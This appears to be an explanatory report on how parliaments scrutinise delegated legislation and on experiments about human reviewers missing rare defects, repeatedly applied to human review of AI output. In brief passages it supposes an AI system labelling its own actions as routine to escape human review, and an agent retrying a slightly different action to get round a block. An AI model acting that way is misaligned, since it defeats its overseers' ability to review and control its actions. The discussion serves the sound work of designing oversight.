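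The regulations stayed in force. Article 39, a children's rights charity that had written to the Lords committee, went to court in June. The High Court dismissed its case on every ground, accepting that the department would normally have had to consult the Commissioner but holding that the emergency excused it. In November the Court of Appeal disagreed. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Challenge upheld to Covid-19 changes to care regime for children* (2020), the court reasoned that the department had found time to ask local authorities and care providers for their views, so it could also have emailed the Commissioner and the children's organisations. Leaving them out made the consultation one-sided, because it excluded the people who spoke for those most affected.

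This victory came two months after the regulations had run their full five months and expired. The barrister Jonathan Lewis (2023) notes that the court declined to quash them because they were due to lapse and narrower rules were replacing them. Instead, it made a formal declaration that the minister had acted unlawfully.

The Lords committee identified the central fault more than six months before the Court of Appeal ruled on it. Its advice may have had some effect, since the replacement rules were more limited. But the Commissioner and several organisations were also pressing for changes, and their influence is hard to separate from the committee's. The committee could not suspend the rules while somebody consulted the Commissioner.

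The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee also recorded its objection in a way that made the problem harder to find later. Its terms of reference included a specific ground for inadequate consultation, but it reported the care regulations on the general ground that they raised policy issues of interest to the House. Its figures for the whole 2019–21 session list no instruments under inadequate consultation, so a researcher who relied on them would conclude that consultation had not been a problem. Organisations that log reviewers' objections to AI output will get equally misleading totals if reviewers put serious concerns in a general category.

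Judges can do more when a faulty instrument is still in force. In 2023 trade unions persuaded the High Court to quash 2022 regulations that let agencies supply workers to cover for strikers, because the government had not consulted as the parent Act required. In 2024 the campaign group Liberty persuaded the court to quash 2023 regulations that lowered the threshold for "serious disruption" at protests. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2025.

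### Signed too early, laid the wrong way

Scrutineers can detect other faults without a forecast or legal argument. The Energy Performance of Buildings (England and Wales) (Amendment) Regulations 2021 followed the draft affirmative procedure, but the minister signed them on 23 March 2021, the day before the Lords debated them. A few weeks earlier, a department had laid regulations on motor fuel and biofuel labels under the negative procedure when the EU (Withdrawal) Act 2018 required the affirmative procedure.

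The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee acknowledged that departments had been under stress for a long time, but thought an effective checking system should have caught both errors before the instruments reached Parliament. The premature signature looks especially avoidable, because preventing it only takes a comparison of two dates. A computer system could block the document from being issued for signature until someone had entered both approvals. Neither fatigue nor volume would make this safeguard less reliable. It would also suit AI agents where an action requires a person's approval and the software can check whether that approval exists.

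The motor fuel error is more worrying, because it affected how much review the instrument would get. Parliament had decided in the 2018 Act which changes deserved a vote, but somebody in the department had to apply that decision to a particular text. Anyone who does this wrongly, or who would prefer less scrutiny, can send an important item for lighter review. The same risk arises if an AI system labels its own actions as routine or high-risk and only the high-risk ones go to a person. A random audit of the routine ones would help find wrong labels.

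In September 2020, the government amended the rules on face coverings in England and then corrected the amendment twice within 24 hours. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee gave this as an example of small changes scattered across too many instruments. Committees that meet weekly could have played little part in corrections made so quickly. The speed limited the harm, but a shopkeeper who wanted to know the rules had to read three documents instead of one, as did the committees' advisers. In a count of correcting instruments, each of these two has the same weight as one that fixed an error several years old.

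### Debates on rules that had already gone

During the pandemic, Parliament debated some instruments that had already been revoked. The government revoked SI 2020/935, for example, on 22 September 2020, and both Houses debated it afterwards. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee traced the problem to how the health department replaced its rules, with each new set revoking some of the earlier ones but not all. The committee asked the government to publish a web page showing clearly which rules were still in force.

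Meanwhile, the House did not debate some instruments that members wanted to discuss. Of the 13 negative instruments that MPs tabled motions against in the 2019–21 session, five were not debated, according to Fowler, though the House debated revoked rules in the same session. In the 2022–23 session, seven out of eight had not been debated by mid-March 2023.

Two of the instruments that the Commons did not debate in early 2023 were politically important. One set rules for checks on goods moving between Great Britain and Northern Ireland, and 20 MPs signed the motion against it. Peers debated it for almost two hours. The Lords committee received over 40 pages of submissions on it, but the Commons had no committee that could have considered them. The other instrument blocked a Scottish bill on gender recognition, and 52 MPs from five parties signed the motion against it. MPs held an emergency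 debate on the decision to block the bill, but not on the instrument itself.

The government might have refused time for instruments like these even if none had gone to revoked rules, so the revoked rules did not necessarily displace them. But people who run a review queue for an AI agent can avoid reviewing obsolete items with little effort, by removing each item as soon as the agent replaces or withdraws it. They would still want to keep a record of withdrawn items that had already taken effect, since those may have done harm.

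### Courts and affected people as a second check

The Hansard Society, commenting on another legal challenge over children in care, called the courts an important backstop against unlawful use of delegated powers but said they do not reduce the need for better oversight by Parliament. The cases above support both points. Within hours of the Supreme Court's ruling on fees, tribunals began telling claimants that they no longer had to pay, according to Michael Ford of the University of Bristol.

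However, the people affected are often in no position to sue. A worker who has lost £200 in holiday pay has no sensible reason to fund four years of litigation, and a child in foster care is unlikely to know that the visiting rules have changed. Trade unions, a charity and a campaign group brought the four successful challenges described here. These organisations made fire-alarm oversight work for people who could not have raised the alarm themselves. Where no such organisation exists, or where it has spent its money on another case, the same fault may go unchallenged.

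The courts also disagreed. UNISON lost three times before it won, and Article 39 lost once, so the government won four of the six rulings in those two cases. Ford points out that few commentators had expected UNISON's final victory. If the union had given up after the Court of Appeal, or the charity after the High Court, both instruments would now look lawful, and a study that graded Parliament's committees against court outcomes would count them as correctly passed. Studies that test human reviewers of AI against later complaints or incidents have the same weakness, because the absence of a complaint may mean either that the item was sound or that the person it harmed gave up.

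The House of Lords' *What did Lords Select Committees do in 2024/25?* (2025) reports that the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee had noticed a series of instruments correcting government practices that were, or might have been, unlawful. The committee called for someone at the centre of government to oversee and coordinate such cases. The faults lay in what departments had been doing, not necessarily in earlier instruments, so the scrutiny committees may never have had a chance to catch them. But because one committee looked at everything, even briefly, it could see a pattern that each department, dealing with its own problem, would probably have missed.

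These cases are weak evidence of how common such faults are. Departments made well over ten thousand instruments in the decade to 2023, and a handful of defeats in court sets only a lower limit on how many were unlawful. The cases include only faults that somebody found and had a reason to publicise. They leave out faults that nobody has recognised and those whose victims never connected their loss with a regulation. They also understate the committees' effectiveness in one respect, because when the committees' lawyers correct a draft before it reaches Parliament, no court case or headline follows.

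### An attempt to give objections more force

Instruments regularly survive well-founded objections in the Lords, so the survival of the care regulations can't simply be put down to the emergency. Peers can pass a "regret motion", which criticises an instrument without affecting it. Lord Thomas of Gresford, a Liberal Democrat, told peers in October 2024 that nine such motions had succeeded in the previous two sessions, mostly over missing impact assessments, disregarded evidence or a lack of consultation. All nine instruments went through unchanged (Parallel Parliament).

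He was introducing the Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill, which would also have given correction slips a statutory basis. Its main purpose was to give the Lords an option between approving an instrument and rejecting it. Under the bill, the Lords could withhold approval from an affirmative instrument and send their concerns to the Commons, where a minister would have to arrange a debate. If the Commons rejected the concerns, the instrument would return to the Lords for a final vote. If MPs shared the concerns, they could ask for changes, and the minister would have 40 days to withdraw the instrument or lay it again, with or without amendments. The Lords could not send the instrument back a second time.

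The bill would have had limited effect in the cases above. The tribunal fees order was affirmative, so peers could have asked for a lower fee, but the Commons had already approved the order by 63 votes and would probably have done so again. The care regulations were made under the negative procedure, like most instruments that Parliament can reject. The bill did not change that procedure because Lord Thomas had received advice that doing so would be technically difficult.

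Baroness Neville-Rolfe, for the Conservatives, objected that the bill would give an unelected House a power that MPs lacked, and that peers could use it to obstruct a government. Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, for the government, objected that repeated debates would delay instruments needed to respond to events. She said departments should concentrate on getting instruments right in the first place, and pointed to new training and a revised template for explanatory memoranda.

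Baroness Neville-Rolfe also argued more generally, about the part of the bill on corrections, that making errors easier to repair gives drafters less reason to avoid them. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice who sat on the Lords scrutiny committee, replied in a later debate that no text can be perfect before somebody outside the department has examined it, because "lawyers will always find things wrong". Both points have some force. In the inspection game, easy repairs do reduce the penalty for carelessness. But difficult repairs had not stopped a minister from signing regulations before the vote, and they give a department a reason to leave a small fault in place. The Hansard Society's preferred solution, which Baroness Finn described to peers, avoids this dilemma by having departments lay nearly all instruments in draft, while they are still easy to change. It would exempt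 urgent cases, which would presumably have included the care regulations.

At the bill's last stage in the Lords, on 13 June 2025, the Conservatives said they would not delay it but could not support it. The government also declined to support it, and promised to keep improving its instruments and their accompanying documents (Parallel Parliament).

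## How other legislatures sort and stop instruments

Under the UK's negative procedure, delay helps the government, because an objection that never reaches a vote has no effect. Some other parliaments have reversed this rule. *Scrutinising Delegated Legislation* (Fleming and Ghazi, 2023) compares the UK with the national parliaments of Australia, Canada, India, Ireland, New Zealand and South Africa, looking mainly at how far members can debate and vote on instruments.

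The UK compares well on technical checking. Australia, Canada, India and New Zealand each have a committee that does much the same work as the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, but Ireland and South Africa have no permanent equivalent. None of the six has a dedicated forum for judging the policy in instruments. Amendment is rare everywhere. New Zealand and India formally allow it but restrict it in practice.

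Members seem less able to press an objection in the UK than in Australia, Canada and New Zealand, where a motion to disallow (cancel) an instrument can take effect automatically if the house does not deal with it in time.

### How automatic disallowance works

The Parliament of Australia's *Disallowance*, a guide for senators, explains that officials must table an instrument in each house within six sitting days of its entry on the federal register. Any member of either house then has 15 sitting days to give notice of a motion to disallow all or part of it.

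The notice starts a second period of 15 sitting days. The instrument ceases to have effect if the house passes the motion and stands if the house defeats it. If the motion has not been resolved or withdrawn by the end of the period, the instrument is automatically disallowed. A government that wants to keep its instrument therefore has to find time for a vote and win it.

Parliament added this last rule in 1937 after an MP, Maurice Blackburn, pointed out how easily a government could bypass a motion, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Delegated legislation, scrutiny and disallowance*, a chapter of the Senate's procedural manual. In March 1992, a senator gave notice of a motion to disallow all the regulations made under a law on political broadcasting, and set it down for the day the government tabled its legal advice. The government never tabled the advice, and the regulations lapsed.

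The rule applies only if a member gives notice of a challenge. Otherwise the instrument stays law, as it would in the UK. A challenged instrument also normally stays in force while the challenge is pending, and 15 sitting days can take a long time to pass. A notice against regulations on vaping products, given on 17 September 2024, was still open when its sponsor withdrew it on 5 February 2025, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Disallowance alert 2025*.

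An overseer could apply a similar rule to an AI agent by having the system undo any action that a reviewer flags unless somebody resolves the flag by a deadline. This would slow the agent less than requiring approval for every action, but it would not undo actions that no reviewer had noticed.

Australian members can also disallow a single provision, which helps when one paragraph out of fifty is bad. This works only if that paragraph can be separated from the others. In 1990, a senator gave up a motion on human rights regulations because he could not separate the ones he objected to from the rest.

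Parliament has changed the law to stop governments from getting around the veto. Around 1930, the Senate disallowed regulations on transport workers, and the government promptly made them again. Since 1932, a government has had to wait six months before remaking a disallowed instrument, unless the house that disallowed it agrees. In 1988, Parliament also stopped governments from repealing an instrument and replacing it with a copy to avoid a pending disallowance motion.

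Both rules apply to an instrument that is "the same in substance" as the old one, and the courts have disagreed about what that means. One reading covers any regulation with largely the same effect, but in 2015 a Federal Court judge held that the new instrument must be identical in substance or legal effect. A block on an AI agent's action raises the same difficulty, because the agent may try a slightly different action with the same result.

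### Who can start the clock

If any member can force a vote on any instrument, a determined minority could use up the house's time. Fleming and Ghazi suggest limiting the power to certain members, such as those on the specialist committee. Canada takes this kind of approach with its Standing Joint Committee for the Scrutiny of Regulations, and New Zealand with its Regulations Review Committee.

The restriction gives the power to people who have read the instruments. It also makes the system depend more on them, because an outsider who spots a fault the committee missed must persuade one of a few members to act. Australia accepts the risk of obstruction and makes challenges hard to drop quietly. A senator who wants to withdraw a notice must announce it first, and any other senator can then take over the motion, even after the time for new notices has passed.

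How well disallowance works also depends on which house holds the power. Blackburn argued in 1930 that the lower house would judge such motions "on party lines", because a defeat there would threaten the government's survival. A government does not need the Senate's support to survive, so he thought senators were more likely to consider a regulation on its merits. UK reformers propose giving automatic disallowance to MPs, who sit in the lower house, where Blackburn expected votes to follow party lines. A guaranteed vote would still force ministers to defend the instrument in public.

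### What the Australian committee does with its power

The Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation has three government members and three others, and in 2024 it had four staff and an outside legal adviser. It checks instruments but does not consider the merits of policy. It examined 1,500 instruments in 2024, down from 1,885 in 2023, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

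The committee raised concerns about 348 of the instruments, or 23%. It flagged many of these because they authorised spending, or were exempt from disallowance or from the rule that instruments expire after a set time. It had substantive technical concerns about 160 instruments, or 11%.

Staff settle the smaller points directly with agencies, and the committee writes to ministers about the harder ones. In 2024 it raised 175 issues with agencies and 79 with ministers. The committee does not publish its letters to agencies, so outsiders can see how many issues it raised with them but not how well the agencies answered.

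The committee gave notice of disallowance nine times in 2024. All nine were "protective" notices, which keep the veto available while the committee waits for an answer. The committee later withdrew all of them, and none led to a disallowance.

Other senators also give notice, often because they oppose the policy. The Parliament of Australia's *Disallowance Alert 2026* lists three motions still open from late 2025, all from individual senators. One, against safety regulations for naval nuclear power, had been postponed four times in November, and each postponement left less time to resolve it.

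The committee's threat is credible because the Senate has never rejected its recommendation to disallow an instrument. What it usually gets in return for withdrawing a notice is an explanation or a promise. Ministers and agencies made 93 promises to the committee in 2024:

| Promise | Made in 2024 | Carried out by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the explanatory statement | 85 | 60 |
| Amend or revoke the instrument | 7 | 5 |
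| Other | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 93 | 65 |

The committee's work led to many better explanations but only a few promises to change the law. This is partly because its most frequent objection was about consultation, which departments could often answer by describing the consultation in the explanatory statement.

Getting a promise is also easier than getting it carried out. In the 1980s the committee complained that ministers left provisions in force long after admitting they were defective. In 2023, ministers and agencies carried out only 48% of their promises within the year. In August 2024 the committee began to publish a list of unfulfilled promises more than 90 days old and to write to whoever was responsible, and the figure for 2024 rose to 70%. The list probably helped, but it began so late in the year that it may not explain the whole rise.

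In one 2024 case, a committee with a veto settled for an explanation. An instrument allowed the immigration minister to use a computer program to make decisions about a visa condition that restricts study related to critical technology. The committee worried that a program could exercise the minister's discretion. The minister replied that no program was yet making these decisions and that only approvals would be automatic.

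The Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation ended its inquiry when the minister promised to put this information in the explanatory statement, though it also drew its concerns to the Senate's attention. The power stayed as broad as before. The committee noted that it can examine an instrument only once, when the instrument is registered. If the department starts using a program later, the committee will not automatically see the rules that the program follows.

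### Instruments that escape the veto

Of the 1,500 instruments, 221 (15%) were exempt from disallowance, the same share as in 2023. The committee can still examine these instruments, but neither house can use the ordinary procedure to cancel them. The committee thought 97 of the 221 exemptions fell short of its standards.

Parliament itself writes the exemptions into Acts before it has seen the instruments, much as the UK Parliament does when it chooses a procedure. *Bypassing democracy*, a report on the practice, says that Parliament has abdicated part of its role in holding ministers to account. The Accountability Round Table's *Accountability Mechanisms* says that 17.4% of instruments were exempt in 2020. It objects that some exemptions had nothing to do with emergencies, such as those for an instrument that raised the government's debt ceiling to $1.2 trillion and for changes to how much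 Australian content commercial broadcasters must show.

### Scotland's smaller pile

The Scottish Parliament, which Fleming and Ghazi did not cover, divides the work differently. Its five-member Delegated Powers and Law Reform Committee checks each instrument's legality and drafting. A committee specialising in the subject, such as housing or criminal justice, then considers the policy. The negative and affirmative procedures work much as they do at Westminster.

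The Delegated Powers and Law Reform Committee considered 209 instruments in 2024–25. It reported 16 of the 198 that came from the Scottish Government, or 8%. Three of those 16 had broken only the rule that an instrument must reach Parliament a minimum time before it takes effect, and the committee accepted the government's reasons. Excluding these three, the rate was a little over 6%.

The committee ranks its grounds for reporting instruments in three groups. Significant grounds are doubts about legal power, questions about the limits of devolution and defective drafting. The second group includes unclear meaning and unjustified delay, and the third is purely advisory. In 2024–25, the committee reported only two instruments on significant grounds, both for defective drafting, compared with five the year before. Readers can therefore see whether a change in the total involves serious faults,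 which they cannot tell from the Joint Committee's overall rate.

The Delegated Powers and Law Reform Committee reported 28% of instruments in the first quarter of 2025–26. For the first time, it made an announcement in the chamber about drafting quality, and its convener raised the matter at a meeting with the First Minister. The rate fell back to near its historical average over the following quarters.

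In the second quarter, from September to November 2025, the committee reported seven of the government's 56 instruments, or 12.5%. The Delegated Powers and Law Reform Committee (2026) excluded three of these when judging the government's drafting, two because their lateness was acceptable and one because the fault lay in a consultation by the Electoral Commission. That lowered the rate to 7%, but even the 12.5% rate was less than half that of the first quarter.

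The announcement took the committee almost no effort, and it may have worked. But an unusually bad quarter is likely to be followed by a better one anyway, and some of the later instruments may already have been in preparation when the committee complained.

The government promised corrections to two of the four remaining instruments. It fixed an error in rules for motor sport events within about seven weeks. It used a correction slip to fix some of the mistakes in regulations on carers' benefits, but a date in the regulations still lacked its year when the committee published its report. In the same quarter, it also corrected pension regulations made in 2023, as it had promised earlier.

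### Does a lighter load mean closer review?

In 2025–26 the Scottish committee dealt with 270 instruments in 33 meetings, about eight per meeting, compared with up to 25 for the Joint Committee. The Australian committee covered more than 100 in each of its 14 regular reports. But the Scottish committee also examined powers in 20 bills when they were introduced that year, in 18 after amendment, and in 21 UK bills.

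The Scottish committee reported 8% of its instruments in 2024–25, slightly less than the Joint Committee's 10%, though we might expect it to report more if its lighter load allowed closer reading. Catching small errors is a better sign of close reading, because a hurried reader will miss those first. The Scottish committee noted minor points, mostly typing errors, in 52 of its 209 instruments, or 25%. At that rate, the Joint Committee would have found them in about 330 of the 1,324 instruments it examined in 2024–26. The rough estimate of UK correction slips for that session was just over 200, but not every small error leads to a slip.

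The Scottish Government withdrew and replaced eight drafts in 2024–25, when it laid 59 under the affirmative procedure. UK departments replaced six instruments in a half-year when they laid 136 affirmative drafts. The difference could mean that Scottish reviewers find more faults, or that the Joint Committee's counsel remove more faults before drafts reach Parliament.

Changes within the Scottish committee are easier to interpret, since its methods stayed broadly the same. Its load rose by 29% between 2024–25 and 2025–26, even though the second year was slightly shorter. In the autumn of 2025 it raised minor points on 22 of the government's 56 instruments, or 39%, compared with 25% in the previous year. If the extra work had led it to skim, that share should have fallen. The drafting may have got worse, but the committee was still reading closely enough to notice. This suggests it had some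 spare capacity at 209 instruments a year, but doesn't show what would happen at Westminster's volume.

### Why the committees' rates cannot be ranked

The three committees object to similar shares of instruments, but to very different things:

| | UK Joint Committee, 2024–26 | Australian Senate committee, 2024 | Scottish committee, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments examined | 1,324 | 1,500 | 209 |
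| Share with technical objections | 10% | 11% | 8% of government instruments |
| Objections to defective drafting | 49 | 7 | 2 |
| Can start an automatic veto | No | Yes | No |

The Joint Committee objected to defective drafting in 3.7% of instruments, about eight times the Australian rate, even though the Australian category also includes unclear drafting. Perhaps Australian instruments are better written. By 2013 a single Australian agency had become responsible for drafting both Acts and delegated legislation, whereas much of the UK's drafting still takes place outside its central team. But the Australian committee may also spend its limited time on other questions, such as consultation and personal rights, and let awkward drafting pass.

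A committee's figures can also change because its own practice changes, even if the instruments do not. The Australian committee complained to agencies about poor explanatory material 103 times in 2023 and only seven times in 2024. It warned that the material had not necessarily improved, because the committee had gone back to raising the point only in the most serious cases. Complaints to agencies about consultation rose from about five to 55, partly because new guidelines asked for more detail. A company that tracks how often its reviewers object to AI output needs to record every change in their instructions, or it may mistake the effect of a new instruction for a change in the AI system.

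Party control also affects whether a legislature stops an instrument. The US Congress can cancel a federal agency's rule by passing a resolution under the Congressional Review Act, which the president must sign unless Congress overrides a veto. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, members introduced 208 of these resolutions in 2023 and 2024, and none became law. Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025) reports that 22 became law in 2025, more than in all previous years combined. The legal power was the same in both periods. Wolfensberger finds that resolutions succeed when one party holds the presidency and both houses, so the number that pass is a better indicator of who won the last election than of how many rules were faulty.

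### Is the power to stop more important than coverage?

People who want stronger scrutiny often argue that reading every instrument is of little use if nobody can stop a bad one. The children-in-care regulations support them, since both committees objected and the rules stayed in force. But the share of defects that review removes depends on two things:

share removed = catch rate × share of caught defects that somebody fixes.

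If a committee catches 80% of defects and gets a quarter of those fixed, it removes 20% of all defects. Doubling the share it gets fixed would raise this to 40%, while catching every defect would raise it only to 25%. A committee that catches 25% and gets 80% of those fixed would gain more from catching more defects. A committee also cannot catch defects in instruments it does not review. The case for more power is therefore strongest where a committee already catches most defects, but no committee knows whether it does.

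Australia's record gives the argument only modest support. Its committee has the strongest power of the three. In a year when it had substantive concerns about 160 instruments, it obtained seven promises to change or revoke one. UK departments corrected nearly a tenth of instruments in the 2019–21 session without the threat of such a power, though that share was unusually high and included corrections of errors that departments or the public had found.

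The veto may also deter careless drafting, which these counts would not show. Agencies may also answer questions faster as a deadline approaches. The nine withdrawn notices are consistent with this, but also with a committee that accepts weak answers.

Comparing exempt instruments with ordinary ones is a better test of the veto than any comparison between countries, because the same committee reads both under the same government, but the usual veto applies only to the ordinary ones. If ministers agreed to change 5% of the ordinary instruments that raised concerns and 1% of the exempt ones, that would be good evidence that the veto matters, as long as the two groups had similar faults. The committee's annual table of promises does not separate the two groups, but a researcher could do so from the committee's published index, which lists every promise by instrument. This would require several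 years of data, because seven promises in a year are too few to split.

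## Experiments on people who check many items

Parliamentary records don't show the committees' catch rates. Researchers can measure a catch rate in an experiment because they plant the defects themselves. They can also change one condition at a time, which people studying the Brexit and pandemic surges can't do. But the experiments below are somewhat less realistic, since most participants searched for letters, objects or tumours, and none read legislation.

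### Attention during a long watch

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why radar operators on patrol kept missing German submarines. He reproduced the job in a laboratory with the clock test, published in 1948. Observers watched a hand move in regular steps against a white background for two hours and had to report the occasional double step (described in Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, 2025).

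In one experiment, participants' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the National Academies Press. Many later experiments with other tasks found the same pattern. The decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that in Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. An organisation that responds to missed errors by reminding its reviewers to be careful is therefore using the remedy that failed in those experiments.

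The review chapter also describes how people detect fewer of the signals when more items go past per minute, even if the share of items that contain a signal stays the same. This is the nearest laboratory equivalent of a rise in volume.

In some experiments, people had to watch between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours. Their performance hardly declined, but they missed many signals throughout.

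### Lost ability or a stricter threshold

A reviewer may catch fewer defects because they can no longer tell defective items from sound ones, or because they now want stronger evidence before they object. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by also counting false alarms, the sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

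Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer can tell defective items from sound ones. The threshold, c, measures how reluctant the reviewer is to flag an item. A reviewer who catches 84% of defects and flags 16% of sound items has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If the threshold rises to 1 while sensitivity stays at 2, the reviewer catches only 50% of defects and flags about 2% of sound items.

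Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether sensitivity or the threshold changes during a long watch. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found that the threshold rose, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. A 1977 review by Swets favoured the threshold explanation, but a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them.

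Some of the latest studies that Hemmerich and colleagues review again suggest that the threshold contributes to the decline, along with lapses in which people stop attending to the task. Klein and Feltmate explain that lapses are hard to identify because someone who is looking away makes no correct detections and no false alarms, which resembles a stricter threshold combined with weaker sensitivity. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology but say its cause is still a central question.

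### Rare defects

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. Their participants searched images somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

If this result carried over to AI output, reviewers would catch a smaller share of errors as a system improved. In 10,000 outputs, they would miss 350 of 5,000 errors at a 50% error rate and 30 of 100 at a 1% error rate. The total number of errors would fall by a factor of 50, but the number missed would fall by a factor of only about 12.

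Some of this adjustment is sensible. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should object to an item only if the evidence is strong enough:

required strength of evidence = (sound items ÷ defective items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Strength of evidence here means how many times more likely the reviewer is to see such signs in a defective item than in a sound one. When half of the items are defective, there is one sound item for every defective one. When 1% are defective, there are 99, so the evidence must be 99 times as strong to justify flagging an item, unless misses do much more harm than false alarms. The reviewer may apply the wrong standard for the organisation if errors have different consequences for the reviewer than for the organisation. For example, a false alarm annoys a colleague the same day, but a miss may never be traced.

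*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' threshold for reporting a target rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. There was no sign that radiologists and security officers were less affected than novices. The true average is probably somewhat smaller, because small studies tended to report the biggest effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

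Caruso and colleagues also found that feedback after every item makes the effect larger. The feedback Mackworth gave kept people alert, but people who are told after nearly every item that there was nothing to find learn not to expect anything.

People are more likely to miss a defect when its particular type is rare, as well as when defects are rare overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who regularly catch an AI system's common mistakes could therefore still miss most of its rare ones.

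*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) is the main challenge to the idea that people fail to see rare targets. Twenty people looked for a tool among photographs of other objects, and half of them could reverse their previous answer by pressing a key. When 2% of the images contained a tool, people who couldn't reverse their answers missed 31% of the tools, compared with 10% for those who could. Many had apparently noticed the tool just as they pressed the button for "absent".

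Participants in that experiment worked very fast, viewing 1,400 images in about 80 minutes. Radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, so Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty keypresses explain radiologists' misses. Someone who approves AI actions every few seconds works closer to the experiment's pace, and a short delay before each approval takes effect would give them time to take it back.

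### Putting known defects in the queue

Researchers have tried many ways to make people better at finding rare targets, and most have failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues ran seven experiments on remedies such as having people work in pairs and slowing them down. The only remedy that helped was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were frequent and people received feedback, but it also produced more false alarms.

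*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists other failed attempts to reduce the effect. In one, an eye tracker showed searchers which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, but they did not search more thoroughly. In another, people who were filmed as they worked found more targets overall, but their catch rate still fell just as much when targets were rare.

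Becker and colleagues then tried scattering known targets through the work. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among shapes resembling an L. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays. In one version, the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T, which raised the overall share with a target to 25%. They told the students afterwards whether they had found the T in these added displays. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no increase in false alarms. Scattering the extra displays worked about as well as presenting them in one burst.

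However, the benefit was narrow. In a second experiment, 160 people looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. The third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 people, who found 75.6% of the ordinary targets with planted targets present and 68.0% without them. They looked first at items that resembled the targets they had been seeing most often, but they did not inspect more items before giving up when there were planted targets.

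Planted defects in AI output would probably work the same way. Reviewers who often come across planted arithmetic errors will look harder for arithmetic errors, but perhaps no harder for invented court cases.

Planted items also take up time. The eye-tracking experiment used one planted display for every three ordinary ones. In the worked example with 600 hours for 1,200 items, that proportion would cut the time per item from 30 minutes to 22.5 and the catch rate from 63% to 53%. An improvement as large as the one in the experiment would raise the catch rate to only 59%. For reviewers with no time to spare, planting defects that often would do more harm than good. Planting far fewer would still make it possible to measure how many defects the reviewers miss. Airports use planted images partly for this purpose. Many countries require a system that projects a fictitious weapon into the X-ray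 image of a real bag and tells the screener about it once they have spotted it.

### Less time, and longer items

Experiments on software work support the capacity model's assumption that the first minutes of review are the most productive. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) reviews one in which people testing a program under time pressure found fewer defects but found them faster. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

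In another experiment, people reviewed requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Those under time pressure again found more defects per hour. They found fewer in total, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about a third of the time.

The effect of length is harder to measure. *First Come First Served*, a 2022 study of code review, tested whether the position of a file affects the chance that reviewers find a bug in it. The researchers planted two unrelated bugs in a code change that covered five files. They expected a longer change to show a stronger effect, but also to make more participants abandon the review. This is a general problem for experiments on length, because a volunteer who gives up on a long item usually disappears from the data, whereas an overworked employee who stops reading halfway may still approve it.

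### When a machine has already answered

Someone who checks AI output also sees an answer before forming their own opinion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such an answer without adequate checking. The clearest estimate of this bias in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

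| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Part of the gap between the columns reflects the help that correct suggestions gave, so the table overstates how much worse the radiologists did with wrong suggestions than they would have done alone. But 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which gave the radiologists more chances to become suspicious than a more accurate product would.

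### Recent experiments on checking AI output

*EduPanel* (2026) reports that experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

In signal detection terms, these experts had a d′ of about 1.1 and a fairly strict threshold for objecting. With a neutral threshold they would have caught about 71% of the errors, but would also have objected to 29% of the correct ratings. So the low catch rate came partly from reluctance to disagree. If an organisation lowers the threshold to catch more errors, its reviewers will also spend more time on false alarms.

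The experts rarely changed their ratings in response to the AI's. This protected them from its errors, but they adopted its correct ratings only 16% of the time.

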